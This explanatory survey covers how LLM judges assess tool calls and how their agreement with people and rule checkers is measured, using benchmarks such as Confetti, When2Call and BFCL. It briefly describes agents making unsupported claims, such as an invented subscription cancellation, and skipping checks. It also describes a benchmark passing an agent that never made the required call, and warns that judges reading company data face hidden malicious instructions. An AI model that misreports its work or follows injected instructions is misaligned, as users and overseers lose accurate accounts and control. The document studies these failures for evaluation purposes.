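# Judging tool calls without gold labels: how far LLM judges agree with people and with each other

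## Tool calls, gold labels and LLM judges

A tool call is a structured request that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, sends to outside software, for example to search a hotel database or place an order. Developers who deploy such a system need to know how often its calls are right. If someone has written down the correct call for each request, a short program can do most of the checking. Usually nobody has, so developers often ask a second language model, called an LLM judge, to assess the calls. The judge's value depends on how closely its verdicts match those of people and of other judges.

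*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) describes how tool calling usually works. The developer puts tool descriptions into the model's instructions. When a request needs one of the tools, the model writes out a call, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The surrounding software intercepts the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which writes its answer to the user.

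### A hotel in Portland

Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Portland. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, discuss this request, which comes from a public dataset named Confetti. The model has a hotel-search tool at its disposal, and the tool's schema lists its name, purpose, arguments and their types:

```
{
  "name": "BookHotel_search_hotel",
  "description": "Searches for hotels in a given place.",
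  "parameters": {
    "location":  {"type": "string",  "description": "City to search in."},
    "check_in":  {"type": "string",  "description": "Arrival date."},
    "min_stars": {"type": "integer", "description": "Lowest star rating."}
  },
  "required": ["location"]
}
```

The tool's name and its location argument are Confetti's own; the descriptions and the two optional arguments are illustrative. The layout resembles that of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling; Inspect Evals' *BFCL* shows one of its items in full. For the Portland request, Confetti's makers recorded this call as correct:

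```
BookHotel_search_hotel(location="Portland")
```

A call recorded in advance this way is called a gold call. The model whose calls are being tested is called the generator. Laskar and colleagues sort its possible errors into four kinds.

| Kind of error | What it would look like in the Portland case |
|---|---|
| Decision | The model lists some hotels from memory and calls nothing. The reverse also counts: it runs a search when the user only wanted to know what "half board" means. |
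| Tool selection | The model calls a flight search. |
| Argument schema | The model sends `city="Portland"`, an argument the tool does not have, or leaves `location` out. |
| Argument value | The model sends `location="Poland"`. |

Laskar and colleagues compared spoken with written requests and found that wrong values and wrong decisions were the most common errors. Depending on the model, wrong values made up 40% to 57% of the cases it got right in text but wrong in audio, and wrong decisions made up 26% to 37%. Misheard words inflate the share of wrong values, so the split for written requests may well differ.

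When a request needs several calls, the model can also make them in the wrong order or leave one out. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), whose system *Switchcraft* picks the cheapest model likely to get a tool call right, give the example of a user who wants to buy 150 shares at the market price. The model must fetch the price before it places the order. If it skips that step and makes up a price, the order is well formed but wrong.

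### Two datasets

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset built at Amazon from 109 conversations covering 86 APIs (an API is a set of functions that one piece of software offers to others). Hired linguists wrote the conversations, each playing both the user and the agent. The team cut each conversation at every point where the agent makes a call, which gave 506 examples. Everything before the cut, including the correct earlier calls and their results, serves as context, so an early mistake cannot affect a later call. Alkhouli and colleagues concede that this may inflate the models' scores, because the models can pick up the right pattern from the earlier correct calls.

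Confetti mostly tests whether a model makes the right call, while When2Call tests whether it recognizes when to make one. Each question has four possible responses: a tool call, a follow-up question, an admission that the model cannot help, and a direct answer. The direct answer is always wrong, because Ross and colleagues kept only questions that need a tool, such as those that require live information or data from a database. They started from BFCL questions and had the language model Mixtral 8x22B rewrite them. To make a follow-up question the right response, they removed the information for one required argument, as if the user had asked for a hotel without naming a city. To make an admission the right response, they had Mixtral write a related question that the tool could not answer.

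The test set has 1,295 questions where the model should call a tool, 1,062 where it should ask a follow-up question, and 1,295 where it should say that it cannot answer. A smaller set of 300 questions, 100 of each type, is for use with an LLM judge. The 2024 models that Ross and colleagues tested called tools too often. Llama 3.1 8B chose a tool call for 67% of the questions that came with no tools.

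### Scoring against a gold call

The standard method is structural matching, which *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) applies to thousands of functions. A program parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a representation of its parts, and compares the function name, argument names, types and values with those of the gold call. The method takes little compute because no tool has to run, and it gives the same result every time.

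Exact matching is also easy to make too strict, so a low score can reflect the checker more than the model. Agarwal and colleagues scored the same outputs from GPT-5.3-chat with BFCL's checker and with their own revised checker. On BFCL's single-turn questions the pass rates were close, at 84.1% and 86.7%. Over five datasets and 155,611 entries, BFCL's checker passed 35.1% of the outputs and the revised one 85.8%. On Confetti the figures were 0% and 53.2%. Many of the rejected calls were plainly fine. Some listed search keywords in a different order, and others left out an argument whose default was already the gold value. In other cases the checker had no rule for an argument with nested fields and stopped with an error.

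Text arguments are the hardest to match, since "Portland" and "Portland, Oregon" may do equally well. Confetti's answer is soft accuracy. The function name and all non-text values must match exactly, while for text values a separate model, AlignScore, rates how well the model's wording agrees with the gold wording, and a near match can earn partial credit. Where a request needs a chain of calls, Alkhouli and colleagues multiply the scores of the individual calls:

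score of chain = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_J

The scores of the calls in a chain are multiplied, so two calls that score 0.9 and 0.8 give a chain score of 0.72, and one call that scores zero makes the whole chain score zero. The revised checker in Switchcraft also falls back on a language model's similarity score for longer strings. So even scoring against a gold call often relies on a learned model.

Where the tools can run, a program can compare the effects of the calls instead of their wording. For BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which come with simulated environments such as file systems and trading accounts, Agarwal and colleagues execute all the model's calls. They count a turn as correct if the final state matches the one the gold calls produce and the model's results include every result of the gold calls. A model can therefore recover from a failed call and still get credit. Depending on the model,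 between 12% and 45% of correct turns contained at least one failed call. The condition on results matters for a request like the Portland one because a hotel search doesn't change the database, so the final state is the same whether the model searched well or didn't search at all.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found such a case in τ²-Bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. A user asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool, the database did not change, and the benchmark recorded a pass. In another task, the agent took all five expected actions and left the database in the expected state, but failed because its reply did not contain the number 1628. That figure included flights the user had asked to cancel, and the agent's total of $708 was correct.

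Vaghasiya and colleagues had three annotators read the full records of 496 tasks from four benchmarks, and the annotators disagreed with the official verdict on 92. On the two benchmarks that score mainly by rules, BFCL v4 and τ²-Bench, they disagreed on 51 of 312 tasks. *Forethought* (2026) describes similar faults in BFCL v4, such as penalties for differences of formatting alone, after a review of the same size, with three annotators and about 89 hours. It does not claim that its annotators were independent of the system under test, whereas Vaghasiya and colleagues call theirs independent. The individual cases establish well enough that the faults exist, but the exact error rate is probably less certain.

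### Why gold calls are scarce, and seldom unique

A company's logs record what its model did but not what it should have done, so someone has to work that out for each request. Laskar and colleagues, at the communications company Dialpad, say they tested LLM judges because customer data lacks gold labels. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), at the software company ServiceNow, say in *AgentJudgeBench* that deployed systems usually have no gold record. They argue that certifying one from real business traffic requires the company's internal tool schemas, an environment in which the calls can run or replay, and an independent way to confirm that the result is right. Few people outside the company have any of these. Verma and colleagues generated synthetic records instead.

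Gold labels are scarce, and even when a request has one, other calls are often just as correct. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a user wants the sales tax on purchases in three cities. The three calls do not depend on one another, so any order will do, and "IL" is as good as "Illinois". Sometimes a different tool would also work equally well. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) points out that existing tests of tool search record a single correct set of tools per request, although large tool collections contain equivalents. It calls this the one-to-one annotation problem. But a small difference from the gold call can also be a serious error, such as an extra digit that turns an order for 150 shares into one for 1,500.

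The Portland request shows how hard it can be to tell a decision error from a reasonable question. Instead of searching, the generator asked for the dates of the stay and any preferences, such as a star rating. By the gold call, this is a decision error because the request already contained the one required argument, but many human travel agents would have asked the same thing.

Gold calls can also be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-5 to flag suspect labels across all of Confetti, and a person decided on each flag. They corrected 71 of the 506 gold calls. They also edited 86 of the conversations, nearly all because the gold call contained a year that the user had never mentioned. Altogether they changed 138 entries, or 27% of the dataset. No person checked the labels that GPT-5 did not flag, so some errors may remain. Errors in the original Confetti labels affect any figure for a judge's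 accuracy measured against them.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score another model's output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice, done when researchers wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended questions that had no answer key. It distinguishes two basic formats. In single scoring, the judge grades one answer. For example, it reads the Portland request with one model's call and returns "correct" or "incorrect". In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie.

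Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scoring can miss small differences between two answers, and its grades are likely to shift when the judge model changes. Single scoring still suits tool calls better, because a developer usually wants to know whether a call was right, and the better of two calls may still be wrong.

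Zheng and colleagues tested their judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in areas such as writing and mathematics, and on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, and this result did much to gain acceptance for LLM judges.

The same study gave early evidence that judging without an answer key is risky. GPT-4 judged ten mathematics questions, with the answers to each shown in both orders. Without a reference solution, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3 of 20. The sample is tiny, but GPT-4 failed even on elementary problems it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong answers it was shown misled it.

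Judging of tool calls can likewise be reference-aware, where the prompt includes the gold call, or reference-free, where it does not. In Verma and colleagues' set-up, the judge always receives the user's request, the schemas of all available tools and the generator's calls. The reference-aware version adds only the gold calls. The judge gives separate scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the choice of tools, the structure of the arguments, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request. Laskar and colleagues ask only for a single 1 or 0. Reference-free judging is the only option when there are no gold calls. Reference-aware judging is still useful in research, because a judge that has the gold call can in principle accept a harmless variation that a matching program would reject.

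LLM judging came to tool use with ToolLLM, a 2023 project on teaching language models to use more than 16,000 real APIs. Its evaluator, ToolEval, used ChatGPT to decide whether a model's sequence of calls had succeeded. Verma and colleagues cite 87.1% agreement between ToolEval and people. Later benchmarks, including StableToolBench and MCP-AgentBench, took similar approaches with newer judges.

LLM judges that do well on chat may not do well on tool calls. In MT-Bench, people chose which of two written answers they preferred, so a judge that shared their taste would do well. A tool call has to meet several separate requirements, and Verma and colleagues point out that a judge may reliably assess one of them but miss errors in another.

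## What a judge can decide without the gold call

A reference-free judge works only from its prompt. It can find an error if the prompt contains evidence of it. Whether that evidence is there depends partly on the error and partly on what the developer included.

### What goes in and what comes out

The judge's prompt normally contains the request, the tool schemas, the generator's calls and the conversation so far. Some developers add the tools' results or the written rules the agent must follow. The judge returns a verdict or separate scores in a fixed format that a program can read, often with a short explanation.

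MLflow, an open-source platform for developing and testing AI applications, has a built-in *ToolCallCorrectness Judge* that needs no gold call by default. The judge model assesses the agent's calls against the user's request and the available tools, and returns "yes" or "no" with a rationale identifying any problematic call. If a developer supplies expected calls, either a language model compares them with the agent's calls for meaning, or a program compares names and arguments directly.

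According to MLflow, the judge's default mode decides whether the calls are reasonable given the request and the tools. A reasonable call can still be wrong, so a "yes" means less than the judge's name suggests. For the Portland request, a search limited to four-star hotels might well pass, although the user never asked for four stars. The judge also requires a recorded run with at least one tool call. If the generator lists some Portland hotels from memory and calls nothing, the judge has no call to assess. Laskar and colleagues found that wrong decisions like the generator's were among the most common errors.

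### Which errors the prompt can settle

A judge can identify some tool-call errors from the schema alone. Others require understanding the conversation, and some require evidence found in neither the schema nor the conversation.

| What can settle it | Errors | Portland example |
|---|---|---|
| A program with the schema | A tool or argument that does not exist, a missing required argument, a value of the wrong type | `city="Portland"`, or `min_stars="four"` where the schema asks for an integer |
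| A judge reading the prompt | An unsuitable tool, an invented value, a call that needs an input no earlier step produced | A flight search, or `check_in="2026-03-14"` when the user gave no date |
| Nothing in the prompt | A conflict with unseen database records, with company rules that nobody wrote down, or with what the user had in mind | The user already has a booking; the company pays only for partner hotels; the user meant Portland, Maine |

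A schema check catches the errors in the top row at almost no cost, so there is little reason to use a language model for them.

In the middle row, the call is well formed, and the error shows only when someone compares the call with the conversation. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2026) presents TRACE, a reference-free judge built for such comparisons. TRACE keeps an "evidence bank" of what earlier steps in a run established and uses it to assess later steps. In the share-buying example from Switchcraft, a made-up price would stand out because no earlier tool result contains it.

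Code can do part of this work. A rule that every order number must appear in the request or in an earlier tool result will catch an invented order number without a language model. This kind of rule works for identifiers because an agent has to copy them exactly. It would wrongly flag the city "Portland, OR" when the user wrote only "Portland".

The limit in the bottom row applies to any reader of the prompt, human or machine. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps that a judge with a fixed prompt cannot close. The evidence may be in files, database records or live web pages that the text does not reproduce, or the verdict may depend on a fact that neither the prompt nor the model's training supplies. For example, a call that refunds 80 euros can fit the chat and still be wrong because a colleague refunded the same order yesterday or because the company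 keeps 10% as a restocking fee. A stronger judge model would not help, but a judge could infer the error if the developer added the refund policy and the result of the order lookup to the prompt.

### Four hundred support-desk runs

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how well a judge does with and without the evidence in its prompt. Mohammadi put known errors into correct runs instead of relying on human labels, which most tests of judges use and which may be wrong.

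A simulated support desk handles refund requests with seven tools. Under a written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and then reply without claiming anything the tool results do not support. A fixed script followed this procedure to produce the clean runs. To make each faulty run, a program changed one thing at a known step of a clean run and replayed the calls so that the tool results stayed consistent with them. The simulated refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, as Mohammadi says a real payment service would. The judges received 400 runs, 100 clean and 50 for each of six faults.

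Four of the six faults leave the final reply unchanged, so the customer reads the same message whether or not the agent skipped a check. The other two change it. In one, the agent stops early and sends a holding message, and in the other it adds an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply.

The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, which ran on a single workstation. Mohammadi used it as both a reply-only judge and a step judge. The reply-only judge received the request and the final reply, and decided whether the reply resolved the case. Mohammadi instructed it not to treat unseen steps as evidence of a failure. The step judge received every thought, call and tool result, and checked each step against the procedure. Both prompts included the procedure and a list of possible faults. For comparison, Mohammadi wrote a program with eight fixed rules.

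The table gives each judge's recall, which is the share of faulty runs that it flagged, and its paired discrimination, written Δ.

| Fault | Rules: recall | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step judge: recall | Step judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | 0% | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Asked for the policy of an invented product | 100% | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
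| Refunded without the eligibility check | 100% | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | 100% | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stopped early (reply changes) | 100% | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Added an invented promise (reply changes) | 0% | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

### Recall and paired discrimination

The reply-only judge flagged 76% of wrong refunds, but it cannot have detected the errors, because its prompt was identical to the prompt for the clean run. It flagged certain kinds of reply whether or not anything had gone wrong. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of 16 cases where the order had already been refunded, and none of the other 50. Skipped checks and wrong amounts occur in this test only where a refund is due, and the judge flagged most of those replies even in the clean runs.

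Paired discrimination removes this effect by using each faulty run's clean original as a control:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

The invented promises show how it works. The reply-only judge flagged 25 of the 50 replies with a promise in them, which is a recall of 50%. It also flagged 17 of the same 50 replies without the promise. So Δ is (25 − 17) / 50, or +0.16, and most of the apparent detection was there before the fault was. A judge that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a Δ of 0. A perfect judge has a Δ of 1. (Mohammadi's August runs included the clean originals of 251 of the 300 faults, and Δ covers those.)

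Sorting the faults by severity does not solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 45% of the rest. After pairing, the figures are +0.39 for the first group and +0.05 for the second.

Recall can also change for reasons unrelated to detection. In October 2026 Mohammadi repeated the test with the same model on a newer version of the software that runs it. The reply-only judge's recall on the four invisible faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while Δ stayed at zero.

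The most extreme case was a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which used the step judge's prompt and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Its recall of 99% is higher than the 14B step judge's 86%, but its Δ is −0.01. Its output still depended on the content of the runs, since it named the exact faulty step in 222 of its 297 correct flags. Only one prompt was tried, and it may be as much to blame as the model, so this result is weak evidence about small judges in general.

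### How far to trust the step judge

The 14B step judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but with a sample this small, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of a company's real runs were faulty, only about 55% of the judge's flags would be right.

The judge was clearly weak at detecting invented promises, catching only 9 of 50. Eight of those 9 were the same sentence, which offered a voucher as an apology, and it caught just one of the 42 promises worded differently. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found that the procedure had been followed correctly, and reported a clean run with a confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it. Taking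 a majority vote over three runs tripled the cost and did not help, because all three runs made the same mistake on most of the missed promises. Checking the reply separately against the tool results seems worth trying, but Mohammadi did not test this.

What a judge catches depends on its instructions as well as the evidence it sees. When the same model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its Δ on the four invisible faults fell from +1.00 to +0.69. It still caught every refund with a skipped check or a wrong amount. It caught only 32 of the 50 invented products and 6 of the 50 redundant lookups, so a developer who cares about such errors should probably ask the judge about them explicitly.

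The fixed rules were as good as the step judge on three of the four invisible faults and cost nothing to run. They missed the redundant lookup because no rule required a particular order of tools. Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that did, and it caught all 50 redundant lookups and flagged no clean runs. But when a real model worked the desk, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 episodes that the other eight rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated twice or escalated without an eligibility check. Some of those flags may be fair. Others penalise any departure from one script, which is also the problem with strict matching against a gold call.

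These results are close to a best case for a judge of this size. The prompt contained the company's whole procedure and all the tool results, so almost nothing belonged in the bottom row of the earlier table. Without the procedure, the judge could not see that issuing a refund without an eligibility check is an error. Each faulty run also had exactly one planted fault, and the invented product triggered an error message the judge could see.

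Real errors were harder to catch than planted ones. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B work the desk itself for 60 episodes. Thirteen failed when checked against the rules and the final outcome, all because the agent stopped too early. The step judge caught 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that read like a resolution, while the planted ones ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the matter. Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they are a reason not to expect the 100% figures to hold in practice. Both judge models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

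### When the judge does not know the answer either

Even with all the evidence in the prompt, a judge may fail because the problem is too hard for it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measured this for question answering. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after finding that 15 of GPT-4's reference answers to them were wrong or badly reasoned. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. The team left out the 14% on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

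Five of the six models then served as judges. Each judge had also answered the questions, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the human markers when grading one answer at a time, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

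| Judge | No reference, judge had answered correctly | No reference, judge had answered wrongly | Expert reference, judge had answered correctly | Expert reference, judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

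Without a reference, four of the five judges were much worse on questions they could not answer themselves, and the fifth, Yi, was weak whether or not it could answer them. No judge was far above chance on the questions it could not answer. An expert's reference answer largely fixed this, but one written by the judge itself did not. With its own answer in the prompt, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.13 on the questions it had got wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B, a weaker model, judged better with expert references than GPT-4o did without them.

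Whether the reference is right matters more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa was 0.69 with expert references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that checking model-written references is enough, which takes less work than writing them from scratch. Gold tool calls can also be wrong, as some of Confetti's were, so a judge given a faulty gold call may do worse than one given none.

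Krumdick and colleagues did not test tool calls, but there is good reason to expect their main result to show a smaller effect there. An accounting question requires knowledge that the prompt does not contain, while much of the information needed to judge a tool call is in the prompt. For example, detecting that the generator sent "Poland" when the user wrote "Portland" requires no knowledge of hotels.

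Other parts of the task are more like answering a question. The judge may have to work out which date "the Friday after next" is, choose between two tools with similar descriptions, or realise that one call depends on another. A model that would make one of these mistakes itself seems likely to accept it from another model. In Mohammadi's 60 episodes, the same model was both agent and judge, and it accepted seven of the 13 failures. This is only a small hint, because no second model judged those episodes and they may simply have been hard.

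Unlike a reference answer in finance, a gold call can also reflect facts that are nowhere else in the prompt, such as a company rule or the state of an account. Hiding it may therefore deprive the judge of both evidence and help with the reasoning, so even a judge that could write a sensible call itself could judge less well without it. The direct test is to judge the same calls with and without the gold call, as Verma and colleagues did.

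### Giving the judge a search engine

If the prompt lacks evidence, the judge could look for it. In *TALE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) built a judge that searches the web before it decides. It writes a query from the question, summarises the top three results, considers whether they support or contradict the answer, and writes a better query. After three rounds, it gives a verdict of true or false with a rationale.

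They tested it on general-knowledge questions against the majority vote of three graduate researchers, who had the reference answers. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and each judged answers from all three models on two datasets. Search raised kappa in all 18 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. Kappa ranged from 0.16 to 0.58 without search and from 0.41 to 0.91 with it. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, kappa rose from 0.38 to 0.70.

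Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers. On the other dataset, AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 accepted 81% of its own answers when it judged from memory and 64% when it could search. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a later paper on the same approach, describes accepting wrong answers as a systematic fault of judges without outside evidence.

The search costs only about a fifth of a cent per answer but takes 27 seconds. A fourth round made the verdicts worse, probably because the extra material confused the model. It was also still hard to do better than comparing answers with a reference. For GPT-3.5's answers on HotpotQA, counting the words they shared with the reference gave a kappa of 0.76, while the best searching judge reached 0.56.

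Web search helps a judge check tool calls only against public facts, such as Portland's airport code ("PDX") or the documentation of a public API. It cannot show whether order 4417 has already been refunded.

### Letting the judge run code

Code execution addresses a different weakness, language models' unreliable counting and calculation. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a poem that had to be at least 350 words long. A judge that only read the poem estimated its length at 392 words and passed it, while one that ran a line of Python counted 321.

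Access to code alone was not enough. Xu and colleagues tested judges on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers known to be correct or incorrect. In the version below, the judge scores two answers separately and succeeds if it gives the correct one the higher score.

| Judge | Without code | With code | With code, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.1% | 56.7% | 71.0% |
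| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 67.1% | not trained |

The small Qwen3 models got slightly worse when they could run code, while Gemini, a stronger model, improved. To help the small models benefit, Xu and colleagues trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. To earn the full reward, a model had to reach a correct verdict, use the right output format and write code that ran without errors in at most three attempts. The team calls the trained models TIR-Judge, and the table shows the better of two versions at each size.

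Training alone does not explain the gain. When Xu and colleagues repeated the training on the same data with code switched off, the resulting judge was worse at reasoning problems and at checking whether an answer followed instructions, but slightly better on chat and safety, where there is little to compute.

Judges that carry out their own checks do not consistently outperform judges that only reason in text. You et al. compared five judges of the first kind with three of the second. On RM-Bench, a test that includes chat, mathematics and code, TIR-Judge scored 83.7%, the text-only judges between 70.4% and 73.9%, and the other four at most 66.9%. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions, TIR-Judge scored 66.7% and the best text-only judge 67.7%. You et al. point out that these benchmarks use fixed pairs of answers and only partly test whether a judge can find missing evidence. The systems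 also use different underlying models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools.

Many of the checks a judge of tool calls would run are known in advance, such as whether the arguments fit the schema, whether an identifier occurs earlier in the run, and whether a total adds up. A developer can write these checks once, run them on every call and put the results in the judge's prompt, so that a small model doesn't have to write correct code each time. Code written by the judge is more useful for calculations that nobody foresaw.

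To catch the errors in the bottom row of the earlier table, a judge needs access to the company's systems, so that it can query a record or read a file before it decides. None of these experiments tested such access for judging tool calls. You et al. warn that it exposes a judge to malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and to unintended side effects. For example, a judge that repeats a refund call to see whether it works may pay the customer twice. Read-only access would prevent that, but the judge also needs a copy of the record from before the agent's call. If it only looks up the order after the run, it will find a refund on file whether the agent's call was the first one or a duplicate.

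## How agreement is measured

Developers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people or a rule-based checker on the same calls. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Raw agreement can be high even when the raters' verdicts are almost unrelated.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) had three models find functions and classes in 16 Python repositories, using tools that list directories and read files. A rule-based checker passed a run if every identifier, file path and number in the final answer appeared in some tool result. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the whole run and decided whether the evidence supported every factual claim in the answer. The judge and the checker agreed on 77.6% of the 1,917 runs.

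Both failed most runs, however. The judge passed 6.4% and the checker 20.9%. Two raters who gave random verdicts in those proportions would both pass a run 1.3% of the time and both fail it 74.0% of the time, so they would agree on about 75.4% by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement Pₒ exceeds this chance agreement Pₑ, as a share of the most it could:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.09

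The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the approximate counts.

| | Checker passed | Checker failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 47 | 76 |
| Judge failed | 354 | 1,440 |

Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low kappa of 0.09 to class imbalance, but that is only part of the explanation. Even with such different pass rates, kappa could have been as high as 0.41. The judge and the checker were also checking somewhat different things. For example, a refusal names no functions or files, so it passes the checker's rule automatically. Elkoussy and Perez also conclude that the judge treated the checker's rule as necessary but not sufficient. That does not fit the counts, because the checker failed 76 of the 123 runs that the judge passed.

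### Skewed verdicts and the constant judge

Kappa also has a weakness when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct calls (its sensitivity) and fails 90% of wrong ones (its specificity). The table shows how this judge would score on two sets of calls, alongside a constant judge, which passes every call.

| Measure | Real judge, 50% of calls correct | Real judge, 95% of calls correct | Constant judge, 95% of calls correct |
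|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The real judge is equally good on both sets, but its kappa falls by almost half on the second because chance agreement there is 82%. *AdversaBench* (2026), which tests models with hostile prompts, traces the description of this paradox to 1990 and warns that the effect is extreme when a weak model fails nearly every test.

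One alternative is Gwet's AC1, which *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes as more stable when classes are imbalanced. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance agreement. For two raters and two verdicts, the formula for that term in *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) reduces to 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two pass rates, so the term is small when one verdict dominates. The AgentLTL figures give an AC1 of 0.71, which is hard to read as good agreement when the checker confirmed only 47 of the judge's 123 passes. In the table, AC1 is also higher for the constant judge than for the real one, although the constant judge never finds an error.

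Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids both problems. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend it for choosing a judge in *Balanced Accuracy*. In one of their examples, two judges checked 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a policy. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B had higher raw accuracy (90% against 85%) and higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38, calculated here from these counts), but A had higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

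Collot and colleagues prefer A because they want to compare models, and A preserves more of the true difference between them. A team that has a person review every flag might reasonably prefer B, whose flags are right more often. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately lets readers choose the judge that suits their purpose. Comparing the real judge's score with the constant judge's shows how much of a high score comes from the mix of calls, and the scores in AgentJudgeBench also need to be compared with a constant judge's.

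### Single verdicts and rankings

A developer choosing between models may not care about individual verdicts as long as the judge ranks the models correctly. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.50 assesses 100 calls from each of three systems.

| System | Correct calls | Calls the judge passed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 74 | 26 |
| B | 60 | 68 | 32 |
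| C | 40 | 62 | 38 |

The judge is wrong on 96 of the 300 calls, and its kappa is only 0.31, but it ranks the three systems correctly because its error rates are the same for each. Those errors shrink the gaps between the systems' scores from 20 points to 6, so in samples this small, chance could easily change the order.

Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of item pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. Identical rankings have a tau of 1. *Judging the Judges* (2025) compared language models that rate how relevant documents are to a search query. Some models' ratings had a kappa of only about 0.18 with human ratings, but their rankings of search systems had a tau above 0.9.

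Even a constant label can seem to agree well with people when agreement is measured by how systems rank. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) started with 256 human judgments and marked all the remaining documents "not relevant". Agreement on single documents was worse than chance, but the rank correlation between the resulting system scores and those from fully human labels reached 0.70 on some measures. The human judgments must have produced that ranking, since a constant label alone would give every system the same score.

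Rankings do not always agree this closely. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges assess 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine chatbots. They predicted that the median tau with the human ranking would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put 34 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the human order, although their kappas were only 0.27 and 0.30. GPT-6 Luna, run with reasoning off, put 21 pairs in the human order, hardly better than chance.

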